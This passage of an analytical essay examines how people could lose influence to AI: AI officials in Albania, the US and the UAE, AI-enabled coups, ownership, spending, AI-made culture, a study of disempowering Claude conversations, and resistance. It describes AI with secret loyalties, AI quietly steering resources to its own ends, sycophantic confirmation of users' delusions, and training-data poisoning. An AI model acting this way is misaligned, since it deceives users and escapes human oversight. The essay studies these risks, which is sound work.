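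Diella's actual powers are much smaller. *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* (Kayser-Bril) points out that a decree of 19 September 2025 made Rama responsible for Diella's establishment and functioning. In February 2026, *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (Shehu, 2026) described Diella as still a chatbot and quoted an IT expert who saw no public evidence that it made decisions autonomously. In *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar* (Media and Information Agency), the government's account of its plans, Rama says that work on a new procurement system is only about to begin. Diella is supposed to supervise the drafting of specifications and the evaluation of bids, while people still make the decisions.

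Diella could also conceal human influence. Kayser-Bril warns that whoever controls the software could favour certain bidders without leaving a trace. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reports that prosecutors accuse senior officials at the agency that developed Diella of rigging tenders, though Diella's development was not among those tenders. If an official secretly told the system which bid to choose, the official would have the effective authority, with the system only relaying the decision.

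The US Department of Transportation has gone further. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the department planned to use Google's Gemini to draft regulations. At a staff demonstration, the presenter said Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the writing. The department's general counsel wanted new rules ready for review within 30 days and said, "We want good enough." One employee understood that staff would in future proofread Gemini's output. By then the department had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 lawyers, to general cuts in the federal workforce. In the model's terms, e was rising while E was falling.

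| Government | Announced role for AI | Documented so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Albania | Awarding public tenders | A chatbot with a ministerial title |
| US Department of Transportation | 80–90% of the work of writing regulations | One draft aviation rule, unpublished as of January 2026 |
| United Arab Emirates | Half of government sectors, services and processes within two years | A strategy, staff workshops and 17 partner organisations |

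The Emirati plan is the most ambitious. Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the country's prime minister, announced it in April 2026 and called AI an executive partner in government, according to *UAE's next AI leap* (Gokulan, 2026). The government also wants to halve the time its operations take. An official quoted in *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026) described the division of labour as "Human leads, AI enables". That slogan would be hard to test, since an agent that processes a permit application may in practice decide the outcome even if the law calls it an assistant.

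The governments in these cases were willing to hand over drafting and evaluation to AI systems, which is how an adviser gains effective authority in Aghion and Tirole's model. None of the cases shows an AI system determining national policy.

### Laws that require a human decision

Many laws already require a human decision-maker. Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation might try to satisfy this by having a clerk approve whatever the software recommends. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice closed part of that loophole in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-rating agency. It ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score,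 in effect treating such a lender as merely passing on the software's decision.

The EU's AI Act (2024) goes further for systems it classes as high-risk, requiring that the people overseeing them be able to understand their limits, disregard their output and stop them. Overseers must also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much. But a legal power to overrule a system doesn't give an overseer the time or knowledge to use it well. In a 2022 article, Ben Green examined 41 policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms and found that people mostly can't perform the oversight these policies expect. Green argued that such rules can make matters worse by making a flawed system look acceptable and shifting the blame to whoever signs off on its decisions.

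American law has a similar weakness. In 1936 the Supreme Court held that "the one who decides must hear", meaning that an official must consider the evidence. Five years later, in the same dispute, it ruled that courts should not question an official about how they reached a decision. Courts normally presume that officials have done their duty.

AI makes the presumption of regularity more important. The law professor Bridget Dooling writes, in an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026), that federal agencies are using AI to write regulations but don't acknowledge which ones. People who might sue over improper use don't know which rules to challenge, because AI-written text can pass undetected.

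Requiring a human official to make a decision is most useful when the official has enough time, can get independent advice and can reject a recommendation without being punished for delay. One way to test whether officials are exercising judgment would be to insert some deliberately bad recommendations and record how often officials reject them.

Even a signature given as a formality has some value until a legislature repeals the requirement for it, because it keeps open a position that a more determined person could later fill.

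### Power without many helpers

People who want to seize power have always needed help. In December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Commanders later testified that Yoon had ordered them to drag lawmakers out. The troops didn't drag them out, and within hours the lawmakers voted to end martial law.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this obstacle by letting a few people do what previously took thousands of willing helpers. A head of state could deploy military and administrative AI systems loyal to one person. Somebody at an AI company could build secret loyalties into systems that governments later adopted. A small group might also get exclusive access to AI that was much better than everyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

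Holding on to power would also become cheaper. *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and co-authors, explains why rulers who need many supporters tend to provide public goods. Suppose a ruler of 20 million people can spend $10 billion either on public works worth $1,000 to each inhabitant or on cash for supporters. If the ruler needs 15 million supporters, the cash comes to only $667 each, so the public works buy more support. If AI reduces the number of necessary supporters to 10,000, the ruler can give each of them $1 million instead of building the public works.

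The other 20 million people could then be irrelevant in almost every respect, but humanity as a whole would not be, because the ruler's choices would still shape society. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) treats a related outcome, in which AGI concentrates the economy and breaks democratic institutions, as a tail risk, meaning one that is unlikely but very harmful. Rule by a few could also lead to full irrelevance if the rulers came to approve whatever their AI advisers proposed.

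AI systems could instead refuse to help, as the Korean troops did. Davidson and co-authors recommend building them to follow the law and to reject orders to assist a coup. In its constitution for its model Claude (2026), Anthropic asks the model to act as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate seizures of power have traditionally needed, and to refuse to take part. Such refusals could protect citizens, but whoever trains the model decides what it refuses. Unless outsiders could inspect and test the systems, a handful of developers would control a check that many thousands of soldiers used to hold.

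### Taxing AI and strengthening local government

Irwin and colleagues propose a token tax to keep governments solvent as income from work declines. A token is the unit of text, typically a word or part of one, by which AI companies bill for the use of their models. At a rate of 10%, $1 of model use would yield $0.10 in tax. Companies that rent out computing capacity would check the reported usage. Each country would tax the AI use within its borders, so countries without AI companies would benefit too.

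The tax would apply only to final consumption. Sales of AI services between companies would be exempt, because taxing every stage of production would distort investment. This is sensible while people are the main customers, the only period the proposal is meant to cover. But if AI-run companies came to trade mostly with one another, most AI use would escape the tax, and governments would have to tax AI capital directly.

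A successful AI tax might weaken citizens' leverage even as it protected their income, because it would give the government the kind of revenue that has weakened accountability in oil states. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if the state became the main distributor of wealth from AI, it would gain economic power over its citizens and no longer need their taxes. Irwin and colleagues want the tax passed soon, while governments still have a reason to look after people. If the revenue went into a fund with strict rules, like Norway's, the government would have less money to buy loyalty with than if it could spend the revenue at will.

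Myerson would tax AI and use the revenue to subsidise education. Firms may prefer investing in machines to training employees, who can demand higher pay once trained, and people may study less if AI reduces what employers will pay for human intelligence. The tax could offset both effects, and would also help preserve the expertise that ministers and voters need to question an AI adviser.

Myerson's other remedy is to strengthen elected local government. His earlier article, "Federalism and Incentives for Success of Democracy" (2006), explains that if voters expect every national politician to be corrupt, they have no reason to replace the current one. Mayors and governors can disprove this expectation by spending public money honestly, and voters can then elect them to national office. As AI lets fewer people direct larger organisations, local offices would also let many people continue to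 exercise authority and learn how to govern. And a would-be dictator would have to win over or defeat hundreds of local leaders with their own staff, budgets and police.

This proposal works only if local governments have real powers and their own revenue. A mayor who depended on grants from a national AI tax could lose them for disobeying the national government. Local governments would also be less independent than they appeared if they all took advice from the same AI system, because hundreds of them might then adopt the same AI-drafted policies.

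## Influence through ownership, spending and instructions to AI

People could still decide what firms and governments did even if neither needed their work. The owner of an automated investment fund, for example, can tell it to sell its coal shares. A whole population might similarly steer society by owning the machines, choosing what to buy, or telling AI systems what they want.

### Owning the machines

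Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, argues briefly that people could keep influence by owning capital. If human work stops earning wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, such as chips, factories and power stations. By default those owners are people, and AI systems can invest for them. An AI system would become a rival owner only if the law let it keep what it earned. Even then it might save nothing, because AI systems are so easy to copy that competition could push their pay down to the cost of the compute they run on.

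A critic in the comments replied that by this logic companies could never grow either, since competition pushes their revenue down towards their costs. Yet some companies earn more than they spend, reinvest the profit and keep their lead for decades, and AI systems that could hold money might do the same. Davidson's case therefore depends mostly on the law continuing to allow only people to own property.

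Davidson accepts that this would leave economic power with a small fraction of people. Rudolf Laine, who has written about how AI changes the incentives of states, expects the concentration to become permanent. Talent is hard to buy today. Jeff Bezos founded the rocket company Blue Origin two years before Elon Musk founded SpaceX, and it had more money for most of its history, but SpaceX left it far behind. Once AI systems are the best engineers, anyone can run as many copies as they can pay for. An investor can then start a hundred AI-run companies without looking for a founder, so talented people without money lose their usual way to become rich. Whoever owns the most capital when this begins would stay ahead.

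On Davidson's and Laine's accounts, at least the owners would still shape events. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher whose argument Kulveit recommends in reply to Davidson, doubts that the owners would keep their position and compares them to the landed aristocracies.

### What undid the aristocracies

Owning capital was not enough to keep Britain's great landowners in charge. In 1750 they held much of the country's productive wealth and dominated Parliament, but they mostly did not end up owning the steel mills and railways. Millidge gives several reasons. Industry created new kinds of capital that earned far more than land. Nobody could buy a share of everything, because much of the growth came from new firms that started with a small loan and expanded out of their own profits. A landlord knew roughly what a field would yield and could charge nearly all of it as rent, but did not know what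 a factory on the same field would earn, so the factory's builder kept most of the gain. Those who did invest in companies knew much less about them than the managers did.

Landowners who held something the new economy needed prospered. The Duke of Bridgewater opened a canal in 1761 to carry coal from his mines to Manchester, and the Grosvenor family grew richer as London spread over its fields. The historian W. D. Rubinstein found that landowners made up more than half of Britain's very richest people until about 1880, a century into the Industrial Revolution.

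Politics did much of the remaining damage. Under pressure from manufacturers, Parliament let in cheap foreign grain in 1846. It later extended the vote to most working men, introduced a new tax on inherited estates in 1894, and ended the House of Lords' power to block most laws in 1911. The people who pushed for these changes had leverage because factories and armies needed them. Owners of an automated economy would face much less pressure of this kind, which favours Laine's prediction over Millidge's.

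AI could also reduce the ignorance that held the aristocrats back. People could consult an adviser that had read every company's accounts, which no aristocrat could do. They might still be unable to act on its advice, because, as another participant in the discussion pointed out, most people in the United States and Canada then had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. But such rules exclude AI systems at least as firmly as people, so they mainly help the humans who are already allowed to invest.

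The comparison with aristocrats is most worrying when it comes to managers. A duke who distrusted his steward could inspect the fields himself and hire someone else, but an owner who distrusted an AI manager could replace it only with another AI system, and would probably need a third to judge whether the replacement was any better. Unfaithful managers were one of many difficulties for aristocrats, whereas nearly everything for the owners of an AI economy would depend on whether the managers did what the owners wanted.

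### How a fixed claim shrinks

Suppose people own half of an economy's capital, and that their half grows by 2% a year while the rest grows by 10%.

| Years | People's capital | All other capital | People's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 1.2 | 2.6 | 32% |
| 25 | 1.6 | 10.8 | 13% |
| 50 | 2.7 | 117 | 2% |
| 100 | 7.2 | 13,781 | 0.05% |

After 50 years people are nearly three times as rich as when they started, but their share of the economy has fallen from half to about 2%. The same thing would happen if all capital earned 10% a year but people spent four-fifths of their returns while other owners reinvested everything. To keep their half, people would have to reinvest everything too.

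The table doesn't show who owns the other half. If AI-run companies have human shareholders, their growth belongs to people, and the table only shows some people falling behind others. Humanity as a whole is falling behind in the table if AI systems can own property, or if companies own one another with no human shareholders left.

Millidge argues that people could drift into this position even if they began by owning everything, because a little of the new wealth would leak to AI systems at every stage. He concludes that keeping control would be essentially impossible unless owners captured all the gains. This is true in the long run, but how quickly people lose control depends on the size of the leak. If AI systems keep 1% of the new wealth that human-owned capital produces, the human share of wealth takes 138 doublings of the economy to fall by half, or about a thousand years at 10% growth.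 If they keep half, the human share falls to 1% after 16 doublings, or 116 years at the same growth rate.

People with a small share of the wealth can still have a large share of the control. Mark Zuckerberg has a majority of the votes at Meta with well under a fifth of its shares, because some shares carry ten votes each. A law could similarly reserve the votes in AI-run companies for people, whoever received the profits, though voters would still need to understand what they were voting on.

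Using that control also costs money. After 50 years, an owner who avoided a profitable but harmful business and earned 8% a year would have 40% as much as one who started with the same wealth, invested in the business and earned 10%. If all owners avoided it, none would fall behind the others. Competition can therefore make each owner's individual choices futile, but owners as a group can still have a great deal of influence if they can agree.

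### Spending

Customers steer production as long as firms want their money. Davidson argues that if people owned most of the wealth, they would also do most of the buying, so AI systems would compete to supply what people like. Even a long chain of trade between machines can end with a human customer. For example, a mine sells copper to a chip factory, which sells chips to a data centre, which makes films for people to watch. If people gave up films for gardening, every business in the chain would eventually lose sales. It would therefore be poor evidence that people had lost influence if AI-run companies traded mostly with one another.

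How much people's spending shapes the economy depends largely on why companies are expanding. In an economy that produces 100 units, people might buy 30 while AI-run companies use the other 70 to build data centres. If the companies are building in order to sell more to people later, or to pay human shareholders, then what people want indirectly determines how the 70 are used too. If nobody will ever collect the profits, it determines only the 30. If the economy then grew to 1,500 units and people still bought 30, a boycott by every person alive would reduce total sales by 2%.

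Company accounts would not show whether an AI-run company was spending to serve customers or to serve the AI's own ends. Statisticians record a person's purchase of a larger house as consumption, but they would record an AI-run company's purchase of computers as investment, even if no customer would ever need them. In the discussion of Davidson's notes, a critic suggested that AI systems could blur these categories and so direct resources to their own ends without receiving a wage. Davidson found this a distinctive and interesting way for the economy to shift towards what AI systems prefer, and noted that such spending would also escape tax.

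Spending gives people only narrow control, even when it works. Shoppers can choose among the goods on sale, but those who want fewer data centres can't buy that outcome. Their influence is also proportional to their income, so people without capital or state payments have none.

### Instructions that AI carries out

A patient under anaesthetic does nothing during an operation, but the surgeon removes the appendix because the patient agreed to it. If AI systems reliably did what people wanted, people's wishes could shape everything in this way. A population that came to prefer forests to motorways would get forests, even if no human drew up the plans or planted a tree. People would then pass the steering test even though they failed the withdrawal test.

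Davidson goes further and argues that handing decisions to well-aligned AI could "increase our effective control of the situation". People often fail to achieve their goals. For example, a government that wants cheaper homes may subsidise buyers and drive prices up. A more competent system with the same goal would be more likely to achieve it, so human wishes could have more effect even though people made fewer decisions. Davidson compares insisting on human decisions in such a world to letting a ten-year-old make the important ones, and thinks that refusing to hand over control could be a grave mistake.

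For the same reason, Davidson finds it hard to see how the people who run the leading states and AI companies could lose their power if their AI systems were honest and obedient. There are only dozens of these people, and their advisers would warn them. Davidson guesses that a future in which AI developers solve alignment but all people still lose power is ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

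Kulveit, whose reply is also self-described as very rough, asks whom the AI systems would obey. Kulveit expects systems that work for an institution to serve its interests rather than those of its head, who is often more its servant than its master. In Kulveit's view, a government's AI could serve either the state in general or particular people, such as the president. In the first case, officials would end up approving whatever it proposed. The second would turn a republic into a personal dictatorship, which both the state and its citizens would resist.

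Kulveit illustrates formal power without substance with the British tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, which descends from officials who collected customs duties for the king in the 13th century. The king at that time had a large say in the duties and could spend the money, but today's king has neither power. Another commenter objected that English kings did not lose their power smoothly. Parliament's side beheaded Charles I and later drove out James II, and the French executed Louis XVI. The example shows that a title can outlast its power, but it is poor evidence that rulers lose power without fighting to keep it.

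Davidson also asked why officials wouldn't notice that their AI systems had begun to bypass them to serve the state, and change the systems' goals. And if an AI system really served the state, why wouldn't it pursue the state's official purposes, which include protecting the people?

An AI system could also take a middle course between Kulveit's two possibilities, like a good civil servant who refuses a minister's illegal order but carries out a new law even if it is unwelcome. It would then serve an institution and still respond to people, as long as voters and legislators could rewrite the institution's rules. Giving everyone an AI system to represent their political interests, as Davidson suggests, would help them rewrite the rules. But people would lose their influence if the AI system that carried out the rules also determined, through its advice, how people rewrote them.

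How well human influence through ownership, spending and instructions survives competition depends on how much time and money it takes to make AI trustworthy, which nobody yet knows. Suppose one company tells its AI systems to make the company as powerful as possible, and a rival gives the same order but adds that its human owners must keep control. If a person has to approve each decision, the rival will be slower and will probably lose. But the owners could let the AI systems decide everything along the way and reserve only the choice of what to do with the gains. This puts the rival at almost no disadvantage if its AI systems are trustworthy. If they aren't, the rival has to spend time and money making them so, and a company that skips this work gets ahead.

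### Are the wishes still people's own?

If an AI system persuaded people to want something and then supplied it, people would only be passing on the system's influence, even if it obeyed them perfectly. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for early signs of this in 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with Anthropic's assistant Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of its four authors worked at Anthropic, and the other two had co-written *Gradual Disempowerment*.

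The study counts a conversation as disempowering if it leaves someone with false beliefs, with value judgements that aren't really their own, or with actions that go against their values. A transcript rarely shows what a person truly values, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured the potential for these harms. They used a small AI model to filter out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger one to rate the rest on a scale from none to severe. On a test set, more than 95% of the larger model's ratings were within one level of human ratings. They also used the larger model to check for signs that the harm had occurred, such as a user regretting having sent a message that Claude wrote.

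| Harm | What a severe case looks like | Severe potential | Signs of actual harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Distorted beliefs | Claude confirms a user's delusion about a plot | 0.076% of conversations | 0.048% |
| Distorted value judgements | A user leaves moral judgements to Claude systematically | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | None found |
| Distorted actions | A user hands over decisions in many areas of life | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | 0.018% |

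At 100 million conversations a day, 0.076% would be 76,000. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those about society and culture, but in less than 1% of those about software. Users usually invited it by asking Claude whether they were in the wrong or what they should text to a partner, and they often accepted the answer word for word.

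Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The proportion with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, though the mix of people leaving ratings may also have changed. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. They rated them lower when they had acted on Claude's advice and regretted it, but users who had adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings. A company that trained its models to win users' approval could therefore make the problem worse without meaning to.

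The figures for actual harm are probably too low, because people rarely return to a chatbot to say they regret taking its advice. Even accurate figures would show little about society's direction, since the risk was concentrated in conversations about personal matters. Society's direction depends more on whether AI pushes everyone the same way. Suppose AI advice changes the votes of 1% of an electorate of 100 million. If the changes favour either of two candidates at random, the margin typically moves by about 2,000 votes, but if they all favour the same candidate, it moves by two million. A few models that hundreds of millions of people consult could have the larger effect even if each conversation looked harmless.

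### Culture made by AI

Stories, songs, jokes, sermons and arguments with friends also shape what people want. Sahoo's *Memetic Capture* (2026) describes three ways AI could displace people from this role. AI could make most of what people read and watch, choose which of it reaches them, and replace the friends, teachers and therapists who help them work out what they believe. People notice when they lose a job, but Sahoo argues that they may not notice a change in their culture, because they judge the new culture by preferences it has already formed.

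Davidson and Kulveit disagree about how far money would protect people once AI makes culture. Davidson argues that people with money will pay for culture that does them good, and that others will imitate those who visibly flourish. Kulveit answers that economists usually take preferences as given, whereas culture largely creates them. As an example, Kulveit cites anonymous social media accounts that have influenced what Elon Musk thinks. The people who run them, in India and Pakistan, live mainly on what their posts earn, and Musk is more than ten million times richer. Davidson replies that people would at least own the AI systems that made the culture. But a company that owns such systems may direct them to produce whatever holds attention, as many companies already do with human writers.

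A more hopeful argument from the same discussion is that attention has a limit, so if 1% of the money spent on AI-made culture went to work that defended human interests, that might be enough to make this work as entertaining as anything else. People could then choose it because they agreed with it.

The evidence is mixed on Sahoo's claim that recommendation algorithms have already radicalised politics and shifted elections. Andrew Guess and co-authors (2023) gave thousands of consenting Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed instead of the usual one for three months around the 2020 US election, and their political attitudes hardly changed. Conversation may have a larger effect. Thomas Costello and co-authors (2024) found that a short exchange with a chatbot reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory they held by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted for at least two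 months. In that case AI made people's beliefs more accurate, so AI can influence what people think without making them less able to steer society.

The idea that people may not notice a loss of cultural influence is hard to test, because it is consistent with both a contented public and an angry one. An experiment could give randomly chosen groups AI assistants with different leanings and compare what the groups wanted a year later. If their wishes had diverged in line with their assistants' leanings, the assistants would have caused some of the difference. Parents, churches and advertisers have long shaped what people want too, but that influence came from humans, whom other people could influence in turn.

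### Aims fixed in advance

People could influence a distant AI-run future by building aims into AI systems while they still have the power to do so. This would be like parents leaving a house in trust, which can affect their grandchildren's lives long after the parents die, when they can no longer respond to anything the grandchildren say. Davidson considers people who give a successor AI their values and let it act for them indefinitely. In principle, the successor could preserve their share of the world's wealth by investing as well as any other AI system.

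Davidson also sees drawbacks. If only a few people did this, their successors might control less than 1% of the wealth. Some people also think a good future is one that actual people work out together. An AI system could simulate their deliberation and carry out the result, but the people themselves would not have taken part.

Causal irrelevance concerns choices made after a particular date, so people can be causally irrelevant even if society follows aims that earlier people chose. If people in 2035 set aims that nobody could ever change, they would have enormous influence over 2085, while the people alive in 2085 might have none. The world of 2085 could suit its people well if their predecessors had chosen wisely, but they would still fail the steering test, because wanting something else would make no difference.

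A revisable aim avoids this but is easier to corrupt, since whoever gains control of the procedure for changing it can redirect everything. Constitutions deal with this problem by making changes difficult. Amending the US Constitution, for example, takes the agreement of three-quarters of the states. But fixing too much is also dangerous. The US Constitution originally barred any amendment that would have let Congress ban the import of slaves before 1808. If that bar had been permanent, it would have bound every later generation to a judgement that most of them came to find abhorrent.

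### Who may change a model

AI developers can already shape and revise what their models do, and in 2026 a US court accepted that this influence could be a security risk. Anthropic allowed the military to use Claude, but not for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the Department of War demanded a contract that permitted all lawful uses, Anthropic refused, and in March the department excluded Claude from its supply chain. One of its reasons was that Anthropic could alter the model's guardrails and its weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves.

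On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. The law covers the risk that somebody might "manipulate" a product so that it fails, and the majority held that a good motive made no difference, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why". According to *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026), the court found that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might change Claude's design. It did not find that Anthropic had ever disabled Claude for the military.

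Anthropic had said that it had no back door or remote switch. The majority replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the department couldn't rely on systems "trapped in amber". This is a practical case of the choice between fixed and revisable aims. A customer that never updated its model would avoid the developer's later decisions, but it would keep the effects of earlier ones and soon have an outdated model. Accepting updates means accepting the developer's continuing influence, which is hard to check. At a hearing in a related case, government lawyers described AI models as "staggeringly enormous and opaque", according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

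Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law targets deception and sabotage, not a contractor that openly enforces limits on how its product is used. She warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the government's terms or risk the same label. In August a federal court in California had set aside a parallel designation under a narrower law. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the Washington case, and Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought a rehearing was likely because the full court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

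Both sides assumed that human decisions about a model's design and permitted uses affect what it will do, but they disagreed about who should make those decisions. If developers may set limits, a few companies gain influence that no voter gave them. If the government may insist on every lawful use, the only limits are those legislators write into law, which gives citizens more say in principle but removes a check on officials who want to use AI against them. In both cases, the influence is human only as long as people at the companies or in government decide what the next version should be like. Developers who let the current model choose its successor's aims, and approved its choices without being able to judge them, would also just be passing on an AI's decisions.

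## Resistance, and whether lost influence could be regained

In 2026 people still decide what AI systems may do, though courts may have to settle which people decide. To become causally irrelevant, people would have to lose that power everywhere. The full argument that this could happen and would be permanent has five premises.

1. AI becomes better than people at production, coordination and government.
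2. Competition punishes firms and states that keep people involved.
3. When people lose influence in one domain, they become less able to defend it in the others.
4. People don't stop the process in time.
5. They can't undo the loss afterwards.

Premise 1 is about what AI can do, but the others are about how people and institutions respond, so any of them could be false even if AI surpassed people at everything. If premises 2 to 5 each had an 80% chance of being true, given that the earlier ones were true, the chance of all four being true would be only 41%. If only premise 5 were false, people could still become irrelevant, but perhaps only for a time.

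### When competition forces people out

Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push people out of governments as well as firms. They cite a 2024 article in which MacInnes and co-authors write that "what is effective becomes mandatory". A country that relied on people for defence or regulation could fall behind one that gave more power to AI. Rulers might also prefer AI officials they could control, because these wouldn't take bribes or build a following of their own.

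How strongly competition pushes a firm to remove people depends on how much it costs to keep them and whether rivals bear the same cost. Suppose human oversight adds 5% to a company's costs. A supermarket with a 3% profit margin would lose money if its rivals dropped their oversight and cut prices. A software company with a 30% margin could keep paying for decades, though its shareholders might object. A monopolist could also keep people, but it would face no penalty for removing them.

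If the law requires every firm to pay for human workers, none of them falls behind its competitors by doing so. US airlines compete on price, but none can undercut the others by flying with one pilot, because federal rules require at least two. New Jersey has banned self-service petrol since 1949, so its stations still employ attendants. Such rules work best when the work has to be done locally. If New Jersey required a person to approve every step in a steel mill, builders in the state would buy steel from somewhere else.

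No government stands above states to impose a rule on all of them, so they would have to agree on one. Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, thinks this might be easy because only a few leaders would have to agree and they would deal with one another repeatedly. A simple game shows when he would be right. Two countries each get 3 points a year if both keep people in command of their armed forces, and 1 point if both hand command to AI. If only one hands it over, that country gets 5 points and the other gets none.

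In any single year, each country does better by handing over command, whatever the other does. Over many years, a country that breaks the agreement gains 2 points a year until the other notices and does the same, and then loses 2 points a year for good. Let δ be how much a country values next year's points relative to this year's, and k the number of years it takes to notice a violation. Keeping the agreement is worthwhile if

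δᵏ ≥ 1/2.

If violations come to light within a year, δ has to be only 0.5. If they take five years, it has to be 0.87.

Arms control has roughly fit this model. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles under a 1987 treaty that let each side inspect the other's bases. The Soviet Union also signed the 1972 ban on biological weapons, which had no inspections, and then secretly expanded its programme. AI could be hard to inspect. In his best case against his own view, Davidson imagines a country sending an AI system to check a rival's AI. The inspecting system would need to see all the training data and code, but the rival would fear that it was a spy, because nobody had checked it.

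The model also assumes that the cheated country can retaliate. If a country could win outright with a few years' lead in military AI, its rival would have no later round in which to punish it, and even patient leaders might race. Premise 2 is therefore more convincing for rival armies than for firms under a common government.

### How losses could spread

One objection to premise 3 is that society has checks and balances. If firms stop serving people, the state can regulate them, and if the state stops serving people, public opinion can turn against it. Kulveit and colleagues answer that harmful influence spreads between firms, the state and the public as readily as helpful influence. Tobacco companies, for example, used their profits for decades to shape both government policy and public attitudes to smoking.

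They add that using one domain to repair another can leave people more dependent on the first. If the state regulates AI-made culture to protect its citizens, it gains power over what they see and believe. If voters get more direct control over the state to prevent this, the state becomes more exposed to the influence of AI-made culture on voters.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this account includes reinforcing feedback, in which each loss leads to more losses, but not corrective feedback, in which a loss provokes people into limiting the damage. The objection is slightly unfair, since Kulveit and colleagues do discuss checks and balances and explain how they could fail. But they don't show that the reinforcing effects would be stronger. In the discussion of his notes, Davidson similarly asked why, if the domains reinforce one another and all serve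 people fairly well now, they wouldn't keep one another serving people well.

The answer depends on the direction and strength of the connections. Suppose AI costs people 10 points of economic influence out of 100. For each point they lose in the economy they lose *a* points in politics, and for each point they lose in politics they lose *b* more in the economy. The original 10 points lead to a further 10*ab*, then 10(*ab*)², and so on, which adds up to

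total economic loss = 10 / (1 − *ab*),

as long as *ab* is between −1 and 1.

| *a* | *b* | Total economic loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.3 points |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 52.6 points |
| 1 | 1 | Everything |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 8 points |

In the last row, people who lose jobs become more active in politics and win back some of their economic influence. Jedlička expects this kind of response. The first three rows are versions of the process Kulveit and colleagues describe, but only in the third does a small loss become total. Nobody has measured *a* or *b*, and *a* could change sign. For example, layoffs might anger voters at first but later leave them with too little money to compete with AI companies' lobbyists.

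### Would people fight back?

Jedlička argues that a smooth slide into irrelevance is unlikely, because disruptive technological change has repeatedly produced organised resistance. People whose income depends on AI might form a bloc of "AI-loyalists", opposed by people who had lost their jobs or their autonomy. Many of these opponents would be skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise than earlier displaced workers. Some opponents of AI have already gone on hunger strike or tried to sabotage models by poisoning their training data.

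The historical cases are better evidence that people resist than that resistance works. The Luddites, English textile workers who began smashing machines in 1811, failed to stop the machines from spreading. The government sent thousands of troops, made machine-breaking punishable by death and hanged 17 men at York in January 1813.

The Swing Riots, which began in 1830, had more effect. Farm labourers across southern and eastern England destroyed the threshing machines that had taken away their winter work. The authorities hanged 19 people and transported hundreds more to Australia, but the historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé concluded that farmers did not go back to using threshing machines as widely as before. In 2015 the economists Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck found that places closer to the riots were more likely to elect supporters of parliamentary reform in 1831. The riots may therefore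 have helped to bring about the Reform Act of 1832, which gave more people the vote.

These rioters still had some leverage, because landowners needed people to bring in the harvest. Hollywood's screenwriters also had leverage in 2023, when their 148-day strike won a contract that bars studios from crediting AI as a writer or making writers use it. The strike worked because the studios couldn't yet make good shows without them, so we can learn little from it about people who fail the withdrawal test.

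Nuclear power is a better precedent for Jedlička, because its opponents won mainly through politics. Italians voted against it in a 1987 referendum, a year after Chernobyl, and Germany closed its last reactors in 2023. Voters in both countries changed a large outcome in a direction they foresaw, without having to withhold their labour. However, France kept its reactors and China built dozens of new ones, so the Italian and German voters changed the technology's course only in their own countries.

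Jedlička thinks AI will also spread differently from place to place. The European Union has a tradition of protecting workers, the Chinese Communist Party has tight control over companies, and the United States has left AI largely unregulated. Such differences could prevent a worldwide loss of influence. If people in each of five blocs independently had a 70% chance of losing their influence, the chance of all five losing it would be 17%. But the chances aren't independent if blocs compete. Kulveit and colleagues warn that countries that limit AI could end up weaker than those where people have lost the most influence. If one bloc's loss always forced the others to follow, diversity would make a worldwide loss more likely, because any one bloc could trigger it.

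Another of Jedlička's mechanisms is reactance, the psychologist Jack Brehm's term for the urge to restore a freedom that seems threatened. People who feel that AI is watching them or telling them what to do may rebel for that reason alone. Jedlička acknowledges that others may grow attached to AI companions and defend them. Reactance also depends on noticing the threat, but a minister who gets better results by following an AI adviser may not feel any less free.

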